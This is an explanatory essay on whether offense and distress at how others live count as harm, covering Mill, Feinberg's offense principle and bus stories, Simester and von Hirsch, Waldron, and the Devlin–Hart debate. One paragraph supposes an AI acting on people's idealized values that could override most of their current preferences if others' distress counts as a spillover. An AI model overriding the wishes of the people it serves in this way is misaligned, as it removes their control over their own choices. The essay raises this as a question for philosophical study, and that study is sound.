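# Offense, External Preferences and Distress at How Others Live

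## Whether dislike of how others live can count as harm

People often feel displeasure, disgust or grief at how others live, including what they eat, whom they sleep with and how they worship. Often the conduct does not affect anything that belongs to the person who minds it. Philosophers, lawyers and economists disagree about how much this displeasure should count in deciding what to allow. Some treat it as an injury like any other, or at least as a preference that deserves weight alongside everyone else's. Others hold that it gives no reason to restrict anyone's conduct.

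The dispute is sharpest for liberals, because most of them accept some form of what philosophers now call the harm principle. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed that a society may rightfully use power over one of its adult members, against his will, only "to prevent harm to others". His own good is not a sufficient ground. Others may reason or plead with him for his own good, but they may not compel him. Mill meant the principle to limit the pressure of public opinion as well as the law.

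How much freedom the harm principle protects depends on what counts as harm. If a man's revulsion at his neighbour's diet is itself a harm to him, then the diet harms someone and society may step in. The same reasoning applies to any conduct that anybody finds revolting. The principle, which leaves people free until they harm others, would then protect only conduct that nobody minds, which hardly needs protecting. C. L. Ten (1980) recounts in *Mill on Liberty* that Robert Paul Wolff pressed this objection, arguing that a devout Calvinist may suffer as much from having a Catholic in the community as from a punch or a theft. McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi, in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, call the general difficulty a "scope problem". The harm principle stays liberal only if few enough things count as harms, but it must still count the things that plainly are harms.

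### Mill's answer

Mill grants that whatever affects a person may affect others through him. Critics have often read him as claiming that private conduct has no effect on other people, but Ten thinks this reading is wrong. Mill's region of liberty covers conduct that affects only the agent "directly, and in the first instance", together with conduct that affects others who freely consent to it. He therefore needed a reason to set some effects aside, and he offers one in the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*.

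Mill begins with the many people who "consider as an injury to themselves any conduct which they have a distaste for". His example is a religious bigot who, when accused of disregarding other people's religious feelings, retorts that they disregard his by persisting in their abominable worship. Mill answers that there is "no parity" between a person's feeling for his own opinion and the feeling of another who takes offense at his holding it, any more than between a thief's desire to take a purse and the owner's desire to keep it. The thief may want the purse more than the owner does, but nobody thinks that settles who should have it. Ten concludes that, on Mill's view, the majority's outrage gets no weight at all.

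Mill's main example is an imagined country with a Muslim majority that forbids anyone to eat pork within its borders. He makes the case for the ban as strong as he can. The majority's revulsion is sincere, and it goes beyond religious disapproval, since (in his account) Muslims think drinking wine is wrong but not disgusting. The ban would not be religious persecution either, because nobody's religion requires eating pork. Mill concludes that the only ground left for condemning it is that the public has no business interfering with "the personal tastes and self-regarding concerns of individuals". His English readers would have wanted to condemn the ban, but once they accept this principle for pork, they must accept it for whatever disgusts them. Mill then turns to Spain, which allowed only Catholic public worship, and to the Puritans, who tried to suppress music, dancing and the theatre.

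The comparison with the thief and the purse is the weaker part of this argument. Wright (2024), in *Harm and Offense Today*, objects that it assumes the relevant rights are already settled. The thief's desire counts for nothing because the purse belongs to somebody else, but the dispute is about whether a person's diet or worship belongs to her in the same way, free of any claim by her neighbours. That objection seems right against the comparison taken alone.

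The pork example does not depend on any prior allocation. It works on any reader who would resent the same treatment from a majority that disliked his own habits. It won't persuade a zealot who sincerely accepts that he too should submit if he were in the minority. Mill can still offer him the argument he calls the strongest of all, that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it will probably interfere wrongly. On duties to others, a majority judges how a practice would affect its own interests, which it knows fairly well. But when it judges private conduct, it is deciding what is good for other people, or just following its own taste. Someone who thinks outrage deserves a little weight could still accept this as a reason for a firm rule against acting on it.

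This position is awkward for Mill, who called utility "the ultimate appeal on all ethical questions", because classical utilitarians count every pain, whatever its source, and the bigot's pain is real. In the Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire*, an extract from his book, Ten argues that the difference lies in the order of the steps. A utilitarian may add up all the distress to decide whether an act is harmful. Mill first asks whether the act is harmful, and only if it is does he weigh the good and ill that interference would do, so he never weighs the bigot's distress. Even real losses may be weighed and still not justify interference. In the fifth chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill notes that whoever wins a competitive examination causes loss and disappointment to the other candidates, but society gives those candidates no right to be spared it.

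### Harm and offense

So Mill needs a notion of harm that does not reduce to distress. The usual candidate is a setback to a person's interests, as distinct from a passing unpleasant state of mind. Free Speech Debate's *Prevent harm, allow offence?* points out that people can suffer harm without resenting it or knowing of it. For example, a bookkeeper who steals from a client harms him even if the client never notices. Joel Feinberg, the American legal philosopher who did most to refine the idea, adds that harm in the usual legal sense requires a person who invades the interest, so an earthquake does harm only in the everyday sense.

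This helps, but part of the dispute then becomes what counts as an interest. Ten discusses at length J. C. Rees's reading of Mill, which holds that interests depend on what a society recognizes as a person's legitimate expectations. That excludes the complaints of people who are merely oversensitive, but it also lets the majority, whose standards Mill wanted to hold in check, decide what counts as an interest. Ted Honderich proposed that the principle of utility should determine what people's interests ought to be. Ten objects that the harm principle would then no longer be a separate principle. Wright lists several further readings, including John Gray's, which limits harm to injuries to the vital interests in autonomy and security. None of these readings has won general agreement.

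Offense is a disliked mental state, such as disgust, shame or outrage, that another person's conduct causes. For example, when a man walks naked through a crowded market, the shoppers feel embarrassed but have forgotten it by evening. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others* (2023) reproduces Feinberg's own definition, which covers various states whose only common feature is that everyone dislikes them even though they don't hurt. Offense can occur without harm, and harm without offense. A client whose bookkeeper secretly steals from him is harmed but feels nothing. Wright imagines someone insulting the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius, who recognizes the insult but isn't troubled by it.

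Offense and harm can also occur together, and then their definitions are harder to apply. One of Wright's bystanders is so shocked by what she sees on the pavement that she faints and bruises herself. Ten describes strict Sabbatarians who are so distressed by the licensing of Sunday entertainments that they become physically ill. Illness is a setback to a person's interests by anyone's standard. Melina Constantine Bell has argued that bigoted insults count as harms under Mill's principle because they contribute to objective conditions such as health problems. *Bigoted Insults, Harm, and the Intentional Infliction of Pain* (Miller 2025) responds to her argument. If damage to health is enough, however it arises, the sick Sabbatarian has the same claim as the target of the insult. Ten considers the reply that the Sabbatarian's extreme sensitivity is the real cause, but finds it insufficient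 for a utilitarian, because the entertainments still contribute to the illness and a ban might prevent it.

Wright raises a different difficulty, about believers who expect God to punish them if they fail to stop other people's sins. They see a neighbour's conduct, even in private, as a threat to their vital interests. Mill knew of this belief and considered it the source of the Sunday laws. But such a believer is making a factual claim about what will happen to him, and others may ask for evidence as they would for any alleged danger. He may also feel disgust, which requires no evidence, but it does not show that the danger is real.

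Mill did allow society to prohibit certain acts when people do them in public, including offenses against decency, but he said almost nothing about why. Feinberg later developed a principle for restricting offensive conduct, under which lawmakers weigh how serious the offense is against the value of the conduct. Pomona College's course notes *Feinberg on Offense* raise the worry that, because everyone finds something offensive, a state that may act on offense could end up regulating almost everything.

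### Distress, preferences and spillovers

The shoppers in the market saw the naked man. Bare-knowledge distress, by contrast, comes only from knowing or believing that others live in a certain way, without witnessing it. *On Liberty* gives an example. By the 1850s the Mormons had retreated to a remote desert, yet some people in England wanted to send an expedition to make them give up polygamy. Mill disapproved of polygamy as deeply as anyone, but he did not think outsiders were entitled to suppress it because it was "a scandal to persons some thousands of miles distant", so long as those who lived under it seemed content and were free to leave.

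The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, from whom the terms "personal preference" and "external preference" come, argued that a government should not count external preferences when it adds up what its citizens want. The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's *Preference* describes a personal preference as one about what I do or get, and an external preference as one about what other people do or get. For example, my wish to be rich is personal, while my wish that you be poor is external. If I wish you poor out of spite, that is also a hostile preference, a wish that another person fare badly.

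Distress is a feeling and an external preference is not, and a person may have either without the other. A man feels sick whenever he remembers that the family upstairs keeps snakes, yet he has no preference about whether they keep them. A retired judge wants her town to give up gambling and votes for that whenever she can, though the card games don't upset her. Distress also depends on what the person believes, so false news can end it, whereas a preference about what other people do is fulfilled only if they actually do it. If the family gives the snakes away and nobody tells the man, he goes on feeling sick. If the card players move to a back room and the judge believes they have stopped, what she wanted has still not happened.

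A spillover is an effect of one person's conduct on others who did not agree to it, such as bonfire smoke that drifts into a neighbour's bedroom. A protected domain is the set of choices in which a person's own current preferences decide, such as what she reads in bed, even if her neighbours disapprove. Many liberals would let people object to spillovers and would otherwise leave each person in charge of her domain. But read literally, the definition of a spillover also includes bare-knowledge distress, which people feel merely from knowing about the conduct, because the conduct helped cause the distress and they did not agree to feel it.

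Whether dislike of how others live counts as harm matters for an AI that acts on idealized values, meaning what people would want if they were better informed, had reasoned longer and were more as they wish to be. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal of this kind. Suppose the AI defers to what people actually want now, except where their conduct has spillovers onto others. If other people's distress counts as a spillover, there may be few preferences the AI could not override.

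### One household

A woman practises an unpopular rite at home. A few neighbours hear the chanting through the wall. Many more people in the district hear nothing but are distressed to know about the rite. Some people wish her ill and would be glad to see her suffer even if she gave up the rite. A friend of hers does not share her beliefs but wants her to be free to continue.

The noise is an ordinary spillover. It is a harm if it ruins the neighbours' sleep night after night, and a nuisance if it merely irritates them for an hour. Mill thought that a man who ruins himself by extravagance and cannot pay his debts deserves punishment for breaching his duty to his creditors, not for the extravagance. In the same way, the neighbours may complain about the noise but not about the rite, and they should be ready to make the same complaint about an equally loud piano. Since their complaint is only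 about the noise, thicker walls would resolve it completely.

Thicker walls would not help the people who merely know about the rite, because she already keeps it out of their sight and hearing. Short of deceiving them or changing their minds, only her giving it up would relieve them. Most of them probably also prefer that she give it up, though some may feel the distress and still think the choice is hers. The ill-wishers' preference is hostile and would remain even if she stopped. The friend's wish is generous, but it also concerns what she does rather than what he does, so it is as much an external preference as the neighbours' wish that she stop. Anyone who proposes to ignore all external preferences has to ignore his as well.

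## Feinberg's offense principle

Feinberg makes the argument that Mill left out in *Offense to Others* (1985), the second of his four volumes on the moral limits of the criminal law. He argues that the state may sometimes punish harmless conduct because of how it makes other people feel. *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense* (Simpson, 2018) quotes Feinberg's principle that it is "always a good reason in support of a proposed criminal prohibition" that the ban "would probably be an effective way of preventing serious offense" to people other than the actor. It must also be probable that the ban is necessary, meaning that no other method would be equally effective and no more damaging to other values.

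Accepting the principle as worded doesn't commit a legislator to banning anything, because better reasons against a ban can outweigh a good reason for it. If a ban wouldn't work, the principle gives no reason for it. According to Pomona College's notes, Feinberg also thinks the penalties should be light, something like a parking ticket.

Feinberg holds that harm to others and offense to others are the only legitimate grounds for criminal law, a view he calls "liberalism" in *Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*. An important rival, legal moralism, holds that the state may punish conduct simply for being immoral. Since people often take offense at what they think immoral, Feinberg has to accept offense as a ground for criminal law without also accepting legal moralism.

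### Why he thought the harm principle too narrow

Some cases pushed Feinberg beyond the harm principle. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle* (1973), he discusses a lurid billboard in Times Square that promotes the techniques and pleasures of a sexual practice. There is unlikely to be evidence that it injures people who come up from the subway and see it before they can look away. Yet he thinks even the most dedicated liberal would find the billboard very hard to defend.

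Public nudity is Feinberg's other main case. Someone who accepts only the harm principle can say that seeing a naked body harms nobody, and that dress is a form of self-expression, so the state has no more right to ban nudity than to ban clashing colours. If the sight starts a riot, the police can deal with it as they would a riot started by a speech. Feinberg concedes that there may be no answer to this argument under the harm principle alone. The offense principle provides one, because public nudity acutely embarrasses almost everyone, and even people who can control their feelings may resent having to.

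Feinberg adopted the principle reluctantly. People take genuine offense at advertisements and inane chatter, and prejudice can make them recoil from innocent activities. So in 1973 he attached two conditions. The first, universality, requires that almost any person chosen at random from the nation would react the same way, whatever their sect, race, age or sex. The second, reasonable avoidability, denies protection to anyone who could avoid the experience without unreasonable effort. He opposed bans on obscene books because of the second condition, since people aren't exposed to a book's contents unless they open it, and anyone who opens it by mistake can close it.

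Feinberg distinguishes offense from harm, even minor harm, because offended states pass. Simester and von Hirsch (2002), in *Rethinking the Offense Principle*, explain the difference in terms of opportunities. A broken arm limits what a person can do next month, but a disgusting sight usually doesn't. On Simpson's reading, disgust, embarrassment and shock all seize a person's attention, so that she can't help dwelling on whatever caused them.

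Feinberg admits that unpleasant experiences become harmful when they are intense, prolonged or frequent enough, or come at a bad enough moment, to get in the way of a person's interests. Petersen (2016), in *No Offense! On the Offense Principle and Some New Challenges*, goes further and argues that offense belongs under the harm principle altogether, because if disgust makes a life go even slightly worse, it is a slight harm. He thinks the only way to avoid this conclusion is to accept a rather implausible theory of well-being, a version of the view that some things are good or bad for people whatever their attitudes to them.

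Petersen may be right about well-being, but counting disgust as a harm would leave most of Feinberg's problem unsolved, because legislators would still need separate rules for it. Simester and von Hirsch point out that avoidability matters only for offense. It is often reasonable to tell people to look away from a poster, but nobody excuses an assault because the victim could have crossed the street.

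### The bus ride and the law of nuisance

In his best-known argument, Feinberg asks the reader to imagine riding a bus to an important appointment while other passengers do a series of offensive things, none of which harms anyone. He tells thirty-one such stories and sorts them into six groups by the reaction they provoke. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Liberalism, Toleration, and Freedom of Speech* (2023) reproduce them all.

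The first group affronts the senses. One passenger scratches his fingernails across a slate and refuses a polite request to stop. The second group is about disgust, and includes picnickers who gorge themselves, vomit onto the tablecloth and eat the vomit. In the third, which concerns moral, religious and patriotic feeling, angry mourners rip open a coffin and smash the corpse's face with hammers, and a man blows his nose on an American flag. The fourth group is about shame and embarrassment, and ranges from a naked passenger to couples having sex in the next seats. In the fifth, which is merely tedious, a friendly stranger chatters while the reader tries to read a newspaper. The last group is about fear, humiliation and anger. One man juggles a realistic toy grenade, another wears a swastika armband, and others carry banners that insult Catholics, Jews, black people or women.

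Brubaker, in a 1986 review titled *Offense to Others*, explains that Feinberg uses the stories to try to show his reader that rejecting a conclusion would mean abandoning other convictions the reader would be reluctant to give up. Someone who thinks the police should be able to remove the vomiting picnickers, while agreeing that they harm nobody, already accepts offense as a ground for law. But the same reader probably doesn't want to prosecute the bore, or the man whose orange and crimson shirt is painful to look at, so Feinberg also needs a way to tell the cases apart.

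The reader's judgment of these stories depends a lot on the setting. The passengers can't get away without missing their appointments, and in several stories every other seat is taken. A reader who would ban the picnic on the bus needn't conclude that the law should stop the same picnic in an empty field. The corpse story raises a further doubt, because a reader may object more to what the mourners do to the dead man than to having to watch it. Feinberg calls that kind of reaction profound offense and treats it separately.

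Feinberg borrows from the law of nuisance to sort the cases. That law governs things like loud noises and foul smells that trouble the neighbours. A court in a nuisance case weighs how badly the neighbours suffer against how useful the defendant's activity is. Feinberg thinks offensive acts are objectionable for roughly the same reason as nuisances. They are distractions, "unwelcome demands on one's attention", and they make it hard to get on with one's work or leisure in a place one can't reasonably be expected to leave.

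As Simpson explains, this comparison gives Feinberg a justification that a liberal can accept. A passenger who meant to prepare for her appointment spends the journey coping with the picnickers instead, so their freedom to eat as they like reduces her own freedom. The state can take her side without declaring the picnic immoral. This account is plausible for the bus, where she can't escape, but less convincing for a person who could easily turn away and chooses to keep brooding.

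### The balancing test

Feinberg asks legislators to weigh the seriousness of the offense against the reasonableness of the conduct. Seriousness begins with magnitude, which depends on intensity, duration and extent. Intensity is how bad the experience is, so Feinberg's vomiting picnickers cause more intense offense than his man in the loud shirt. Duration is how long the experience lasts, so a couple who fondle each other for a whole bus journey cause more offense than a couple who kiss goodbye at a stop.

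Extent is how widely people would share the reaction. In 1973 Feinberg required near-universality, but by 1985 extent was only one of several factors he weighed. The difference matters for the last group of bus stories. A banner mocking the Pope may enrage a Catholic passenger but leave a random member of the public unmoved, so under the old condition the Catholic would have had no grounds for complaint.

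The next factor is reasonable avoidability. The easier an experience is to avoid, the less serious the offense, so Feinberg considers pornography in an adult cinema much less serious than pornography on a billboard. He also considers whether the person consented to the risk. Someone who buys a ticket to a film advertised as explicit has accepted the chance of being shocked, so Feinberg gives her shock no weight.

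Feinberg also discounts offense that people feel only because they are abnormally susceptible to it. Nuisance law has a similar rule. In the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rogers v. Elliott* (1888), a man sued over a church bell, claiming that its loud, sharp sound did him great damage because of his physical condition. According to PastPaperHero's case summary, the court asked only whether the ringing would disturb people of ordinary sensibilities, and he lost. Under the same test, Ten's Sabbatarians, who fall ill over Sunday entertainments, would presumably lose too.

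Discounting unusually sensitive reactions protects people's liberty from those who are most easily offended, but "ordinary" sensitivity tends to mean the majority's. The dissertation *Offensive Conduct* objects that the law's "standard person" neglects groups whose vulnerability is natural or has social causes, and argues that lawmakers should routinely consider protecting them. A death-camp survivor's reaction to the swastika armband is unusually strong, but it would be perverse to discount it for that reason.

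Against the offense, Feinberg first weighs how important the conduct is to the person doing it. The more central it is to her way of life, the stronger her claim to continue. Oraegbunam (2020), in *A Critique of the Independence of the 'Offense Principle'*, reports that Feinberg uses this standard to exempt all private consensual sex and spontaneous gestures of affection in public, whichever group the couple belongs to.

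Then the legislator considers the conduct's value to society. Feinberg thinks open discussion is so useful that "no degree of offensiveness in the expressed opinion itself" can justify suppressing it. But the law may still restrict how an opinion is expressed, for example by stopping a man from shouting his view of the Pope through a loudspeaker at midnight.

Feinberg also considers whether the person could do the same thing at another time or place with less offense, and what the locality is like. A neon sign for a strip club is more reasonable in an entertainment district than opposite a primary school. Finally, spite and malice count against the conduct. The man with the toy grenade only wants to frighten the other passengers, so stopping him deprives him of nothing that deserves much respect.

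There is no formula for combining these factors. Simester and von Hirsch note that Feinberg favours liberty in the weighing, so a ban is justified only if the factors strongly support it. Even so, two conscientious legislators who agree about every factor could disagree about whether to ban the conduct.

### The household rite in two places

Suppose the woman with the unpopular rite performs it in the market square one Saturday. She chants for an hour and pours a bowl of animal blood over her head. She means no harm to anyone. The table compares this with the same rite performed in her house, where the walls are thick enough that nobody outside can hear.

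| Factor | In the square | At home |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity and duration | Strong disgust, for an hour among stallholders and a minute or so among shoppers | No witnesses |
| Extent | Most people present | No witnesses |
| Avoidability | Hard for stallholders, easy for most shoppers | Complete |
| Consent to the risk | None | Any guests have accepted it |
| Personal importance | Very high | Very high |
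| Other times and places | Her house, if the rite allows it | None |
| Locality | A place that people need for their shopping | Her own property |
| Malice | None | None |

Personal importance is the same in both places, as is the absence of malice, so neither explains why the verdicts differ. The verdict turns mainly on avoidability and on whether she has somewhere else to go. Simester and von Hirsch call each of these the obverse of the other. In the square the stallholders can't leave without losing a day's trade, while she can go home. If the law forbids the rite at home, she has to give it up, and what it spares other people is at most the thought of it. So a legislator applying Feinberg's test could keep the blood out of the square during market hours, but should leave her alone in her house. (Feinberg has a separate argument about the people who are distressed just to know about the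 rite.)

Small changes to the facts can reverse the first verdict. If her faith requires the rite to take place at the spring in the middle of the square, she has no alternative, and its importance to her counts in full. The legislator should then look for a milder measure that works as well as a ban, such as a screen or restricting the rite to an hour at dawn. If she only chants and leaves out the blood, the offense is minor and she may stay. If she gives a speech in favour of her religion, the opinion is immune from prohibition however much the crowd hates it. But if she chose the spot to disgust a stallholder who had complained about her, that motive counts against her.

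Now suppose the butcher at the next stall has blood up to his elbows and nobody minds. The crowd is disgusted by the religion, not the blood. Feinberg's test measures how strong and widespread the disgust is, and the disgust is just as strong when prejudice produces it.

### Whether the conduct must also be a wrong

Feinberg says that when virtually everyone takes intense offense and the conduct has hardly any value of its own, "prohibition seems reasonable even when the protected sensibilities are not". Simester and von Hirsch reply that disliking something, however intensely, is never enough, and that a person who calls conduct offensive should be able to say what is wrong with it. They find this requirement missing from Feinberg's account.

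Simester and von Hirsch give the example of a garish Day-Glo orange tie. If a stranger's tie annoys me, he has done nothing improper, since he has no general duty to spare my taste. I would have a complaint if he wore it to my birthday party knowing that I hate the colour, or if we were about to spend three months together on a submarine. Each complaint rests on a reason beyond my dislike. The reasons that justify a criminal law will differ from those that justify a complaint at a party, but Simester and von Hirsch insist that the state must also have reasons beyond dislike.

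They also point out that a criminal conviction censures the offender, so the state ought to be able to say what he did to deserve it. And they worry about changes in public mood. If enough people became sufficiently irritated by beggars, Feinberg's test could in principle support a ban on begging, even though beggars may have no other way to live. That would count against a ban, but enough irritation could outweigh it.

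Insult and exhibitionism are their two standard examples of offensive wrongs. An insult denies a person the respect owed to human dignity. Exhibitionism is a kind of reverse privacy violation, because it forces people into someone else's intimate life. Convention helps determine what counts as either, so bare legs are now acceptable on an English street but bare genitals are not. But breaking a convention isn't automatically a wrong. If Alabama still had a convention against people of different races touching in public, an interracial couple holding hands in a park would upset many onlookers without wronging any of them.

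On this view the woman in the square has a stronger position. She isn't insulting the stallholders, and their disgust gives the law no reason to move her unless they can show that she is forcing something intimate on them or treating them inconsiderately in some other way. If she were at home, there would be nothing to weigh, because Simester and von Hirsch think exhibitionism is impossible without an audience. Feinberg treats the lack of an audience as one factor in her favour.

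Petersen thinks Simester and von Hirsch have misread Feinberg, who says near the start of his book that the disliked state must "be produced wrongfully by another party". Pomona College's notes also list the violation of someone's rights among Feinberg's requirements. Simester and von Hirsch know about the wrongfulness requirement, but they think Feinberg empties it of content. Feinberg goes on to say that there is always a wrong when someone causes an offended state in another person without justification or excuse, and on their reading he then ignores the matter for the rest of the book.

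Petersen seems right about what Feinberg says, but that doesn't remove the difficulty. A legislator deciding whether the woman had a justification for pouring blood in the square would have to consider how much the rite matters to her, how badly it upsets the stallholders and whether she could have done it elsewhere. Those are the factors in the balancing test, so the requirement of a wrong can't screen out cases before the test is applied. Simester and von Hirsch want the legislator to identify the wrong before balancing.

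Feinberg doesn't ask whether people's feelings are reasonable because official judgments of that kind, he writes, would be "dangerous and distinctly contrary to liberal principles". The danger is clear when the feelings concern an unpopular religion. But Simester and von Hirsch can reply that they don't need officials to judge anyone's feelings, only to say what the woman has done to the stallholders. That question is easier, though Simpson observes that reasonable people disagree even about when insults and exhibitionism become wrongs.

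Their account has more trouble with simple nuisances. One of Feinberg's passengers hasn't washed for more than a month. If he is homeless and has nowhere to wash, it's hard to say that he disrespects the other passengers, yet the smell is just as bad. Perhaps the reasoning about the submarine extends to crowded buses. If it doesn't, the law has no offense-based reason to remove him, and some readers will think that is the right result.

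### Whether regulating offense makes people take more of it

The begging example shows that Feinberg's verdicts depend on how readily people take offense, which can change. Oraegbunam describes a 1987 review in which the legal scholar Dalton argues that disgust comes largely from culture and is "surprisingly plastic". A T-shirt showing Christ on the cross with a joke underneath shocks people only because of what they believe. Dalton concludes that disgust is a poor basis for criminal law, and that a majority that can punish what disgusts it may use that power to dominate other cultures.

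Simpson adds that the law may itself help produce the offense. He distinguishes raw offense, an immediate, involuntary aversion, from processed offense, the more lasting state that comes from interpreting what happened and dwelling on it. Suppose Ann unexpectedly sees a man's genitals in public. Her first reaction is much the same whatever the circumstances. If his clothing slipped on a sports field, she will probably soon forget it, but if he exposed himself to her as an act of sexual aggression, she is far more likely to remain troubled and want something done.

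How people interpret such episodes depends partly on what they learn from their society about the importance of their feelings. Law influences these attitudes, just as heavy restrictions on smoking have helped make it seem seedy. Simpson argues that when the law treats offense as a ground for restricting others, it encourages people to take their own passing aversions more seriously, so more raw offense becomes processed offense. He calls this the backfiring problem. It can arise without anyone faking a grievance. The objection relies on Feinberg's own standard, since if offense impairs liberty, a law that produces more offense may leave people less free overall.

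One reply is that nuisance law doesn't seem to make people more sensitive to noise, so we shouldn't expect laws against offense to make them more easily offended. Simpson answers that loud noises and rancid smells bother people in much the same way in most cultures, whereas what offends them varies a great deal. Another reply is that some offense is appropriate. If laws against sexual harassment make victims angrier about it, that is no objection to the laws. Simpson accepts this for conduct that is plainly wrong, but notes that in the fiercest disputes, such as those over satire of religion, people disagree about whether the conduct is wrong.

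Simpson's argument is weakest on evidence, since he offers a plausible mechanism but no measurements, and he admits that his claims depend partly on empirical facts. A law might prevent more offense than it creates, particularly where almost everyone already shares the reaction, as with public nudity. His worry is more pressing in a divided society, where a law that protects one group from offense restricts what another group regards as its right.

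Even if Simpson is right about the mechanism, Feinberg could keep the wording of his principle, as Simpson acknowledges. The principle supports a ban only if the ban would probably be effective in preventing serious offense, and a law that caused more offense than it prevented would not be. But legislators would then have to consider the ban's effects beyond the square. Moving the woman's rite indoors would spare the stallholders on Saturdays, but the townspeople might conclude that their disgust at her religion is a matter for the law, and their next complaint could be about what she does at home.

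## Distress at merely knowing how others live

Suppose the townspeople's next complaint is indeed about what the woman does at home. Nobody outside can see or hear the rite, so they can't mention noise or blood. They complain that they lie awake knowing it goes on. A short argument turns this into a case of harm:

1. The distress is bad for the people who feel it.
2. The woman's conduct causes the distress.
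3. Anyone who causes a bad state in another person harms that person.
4. Therefore the woman's conduct harms the townspeople.

Someone who accepts the harm principle would then have to agree that society may consider stopping her. Each premise sounds like common sense, so a liberal who rejects the conclusion should be able to say which premise is wrong.

### Whether the premises hold

Lying awake in anger is unpleasant whatever the anger is about, so the claim that the distress is bad for the townspeople seems true. *Mill and the value of moral distress* (1987), by the legal philosopher Waldron, comes closest to denying it. Waldron thinks we have to look at Mill's reasons for wanting the harm principle to settle whether moral distress is harm, because analysing the word "harm" can't settle it. Mill valued moral confrontation because it shatters complacency and so helps a society to progress.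 Waldron argues that Mill must therefore have regarded moral distress as a positive good, not as something for society to prevent. For example, a man who has never had to defend his views on marriage is upset to learn that a family down the road lives by quite different ones, and he now has to work out why he believes what he does.

Wright doubts that things usually go so well, since distress may instead lead to polarization, chronic distrust and hostility. Which of them is right probably depends on what the distressed person does next. The man might talk to the family, or he might spend the evening with friends who already agree with him. If Waldron is right, society has a reason not to prevent the distress, but useful distress can still be bad for the person who feels it.

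The claim that her conduct causes the distress is less secure, because the rite affects the townspeople only through their beliefs. Cohen-Almagor (2020) reports in *Taking Profound Offence Seriously* that the American legal scholar C. Edwin Baker made a similar point about speech. Baker held that a racial insult hurts the hearer only through her understanding of it, so we must ultimately attribute the hurt to her response. In his view, she could have ignored the speaker or even learned from him. Cohen-Almagor replies that only strong-willed people have these options. A young man from Newcastle might be merely curious when somebody denies the Srebrenica massacre of 1995, but his neighbour, whose mother died that July, may feel the pain too quickly to choose a response.

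Baker's point would also imply that a murderer doesn't cause the widow's grief, since it reaches her through a policeman's words and her understanding of them. The murderer does cause it, and in the same way the rite is a cause of the townspeople's distress. But it is only one cause, and not a necessary one, since the townspeople, like the man with the snakes upstairs, would go on suffering if the rite stopped and nobody told them.

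The premise that putting someone in a bad state harms them is false as it stands. A woman who breaks off an engagement may make her fiancé miserable for months, but few people think she has harmed him in any sense that concerns the law. Most distress passes without setting back the sufferer's interests. Defenders of the argument can repair the premise by restricting it to distress severe or lasting enough to damage someone's health or work. The Sabbatarians who fall ill over Sunday entertainments would then count as harmed, and so would any townspeople who break down.

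Ten considers the utilitarian reply that it might be easier to keep the news from such people, or to help them face it calmly, than to ban the conduct. If neither works, one person's serious illness may still be a smaller evil than the misery and police work that a ban on everything that offends him would bring. That is plausible for one sufferer, but the calculation would be different for a whole town of them. A liberal who doesn't want the case against a ban to depend on this calculation needs some other reason to exclude the distress.

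### Devlin and Hart

H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, offered such a reason in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963). He was replying to Patrick Devlin, an English judge, in a dispute over whether sex between men should remain a crime in England even in private. In 1957 a government committee under John Wolfenden had recommended legalizing it between consenting adults, and Devlin attacked the committee's reasoning in a lecture two years later. *H. L. A. Hart on Legal Moralism and Social Morality* (Cuypers, 2024) quotes Devlin's comparison of vice with treason. Devlin saw no theoretical limits to the state's power to legislate against either. The courts were moving in the same direction. Hart complained that a House of Lords ruling of 1961 had made the obscure idea of corrupting public morals into "a very formidable weapon for punishing immorality as such".

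According to The Victorian Web's *Devlin's Disintegration Thesis*, Devlin argued that a society's existence depends on shared political and moral values, so violating them loosens one of the bonds that hold it together. He based his case on this danger to society rather than on individuals' distress, and treated disgust as evidence. A majority's dislike of a practice wasn't enough, but deep and genuine disgust was a good sign that the practice was reaching the limits of toleration. He thought lawmakers should ask whether people, looking at the practice calmly, found it so abominable that its "mere presence is an offence". If they did, Devlin could not see how anyone could deny society the right to eradicate it.

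Hart pointed out that Devlin had produced no evidence that private sexual conduct threatens a society's existence. Feinberg wrote in 1987 that most readers would probably think that part of Devlin's case could not be saved. (Devlin himself publicly supported decriminalization in 1965, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Limits of Law*.) But a defender of the ban could drop the claim about society's survival and appeal directly to the distress people feel at knowing what others do in private.

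Hart answers that nobody who values individual liberty can recognize a right to protection from distress at merely knowing how others live. If distress at the belief that others are doing wrong is a harm, so is distress at the belief that they are doing what one doesn't want them to do. Punishing people for causing such distress would then amount to punishing them simply because others object to what they do. The only liberty left would be to do things that nobody seriously objects to, which is hardly worth having.

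This works well against giving distressed people a right or a veto, but less well against merely giving their distress some weight. A legislator who gave it a little weight would still leave the woman alone if few people minded the rite or if they minded only mildly, so her liberty would be insecure but not worthless. Ten quotes the American philosopher John Rawls, who argues that if a majority so abhors certain religious or sexual practices that the thought of them arouses anger, then seeking the greatest satisfaction of desire may justify harsh repression, even though the practices do no social injury.

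Devlin asked what twelve people drawn at random would agree on after discussion. Under that test, people would be free to do many things that someone objects to. They would lose protection only for practices that nearly everyone hates, but those are the practices for which people most need a principle of liberty.

Hart also has trouble separating seen from unseen conduct. In Cuypers's account, he defended making bigamy a crime on the ground that the law punishes the bigamist as a nuisance, for the offensiveness of a public act, and not for irreligion or immorality. But a bigamous wedding looks like any other, and the guests usually don't know about the first wife. The people who are outraged usually find out later. Their outrage comes from what they know, so Hart's reason for punishing the bigamist is close to the one he rejects for private conduct.

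### Distress that depends on a moral judgment

Another argument for setting aside the townspeople's distress is that they suffer only because they judge the rite to be wrong. Honderich later called harms of this kind "morality-dependent". The British philosopher Richard Wollheim, whose argument Ten examines at length, thought that even a utilitarian could ignore such harms.

Invented numbers can illustrate Wollheim's reasoning. Suppose the rite is worth 10 units of happiness to the woman and nobody else minds it, so a utilitarian should let her continue. Now a thousand people come to believe that it is wrong, and each loses 0.02 units worrying about it. Together they lose 20 units, more than she gains. The rite has become wrong only because people came to think it wrong. Their belief was false when they formed it, but the distress it caused made it true. Wollheim found this absurd and concluded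 that a utilitarian must calculate "as if in a world prior to the adoption of moral attitudes".

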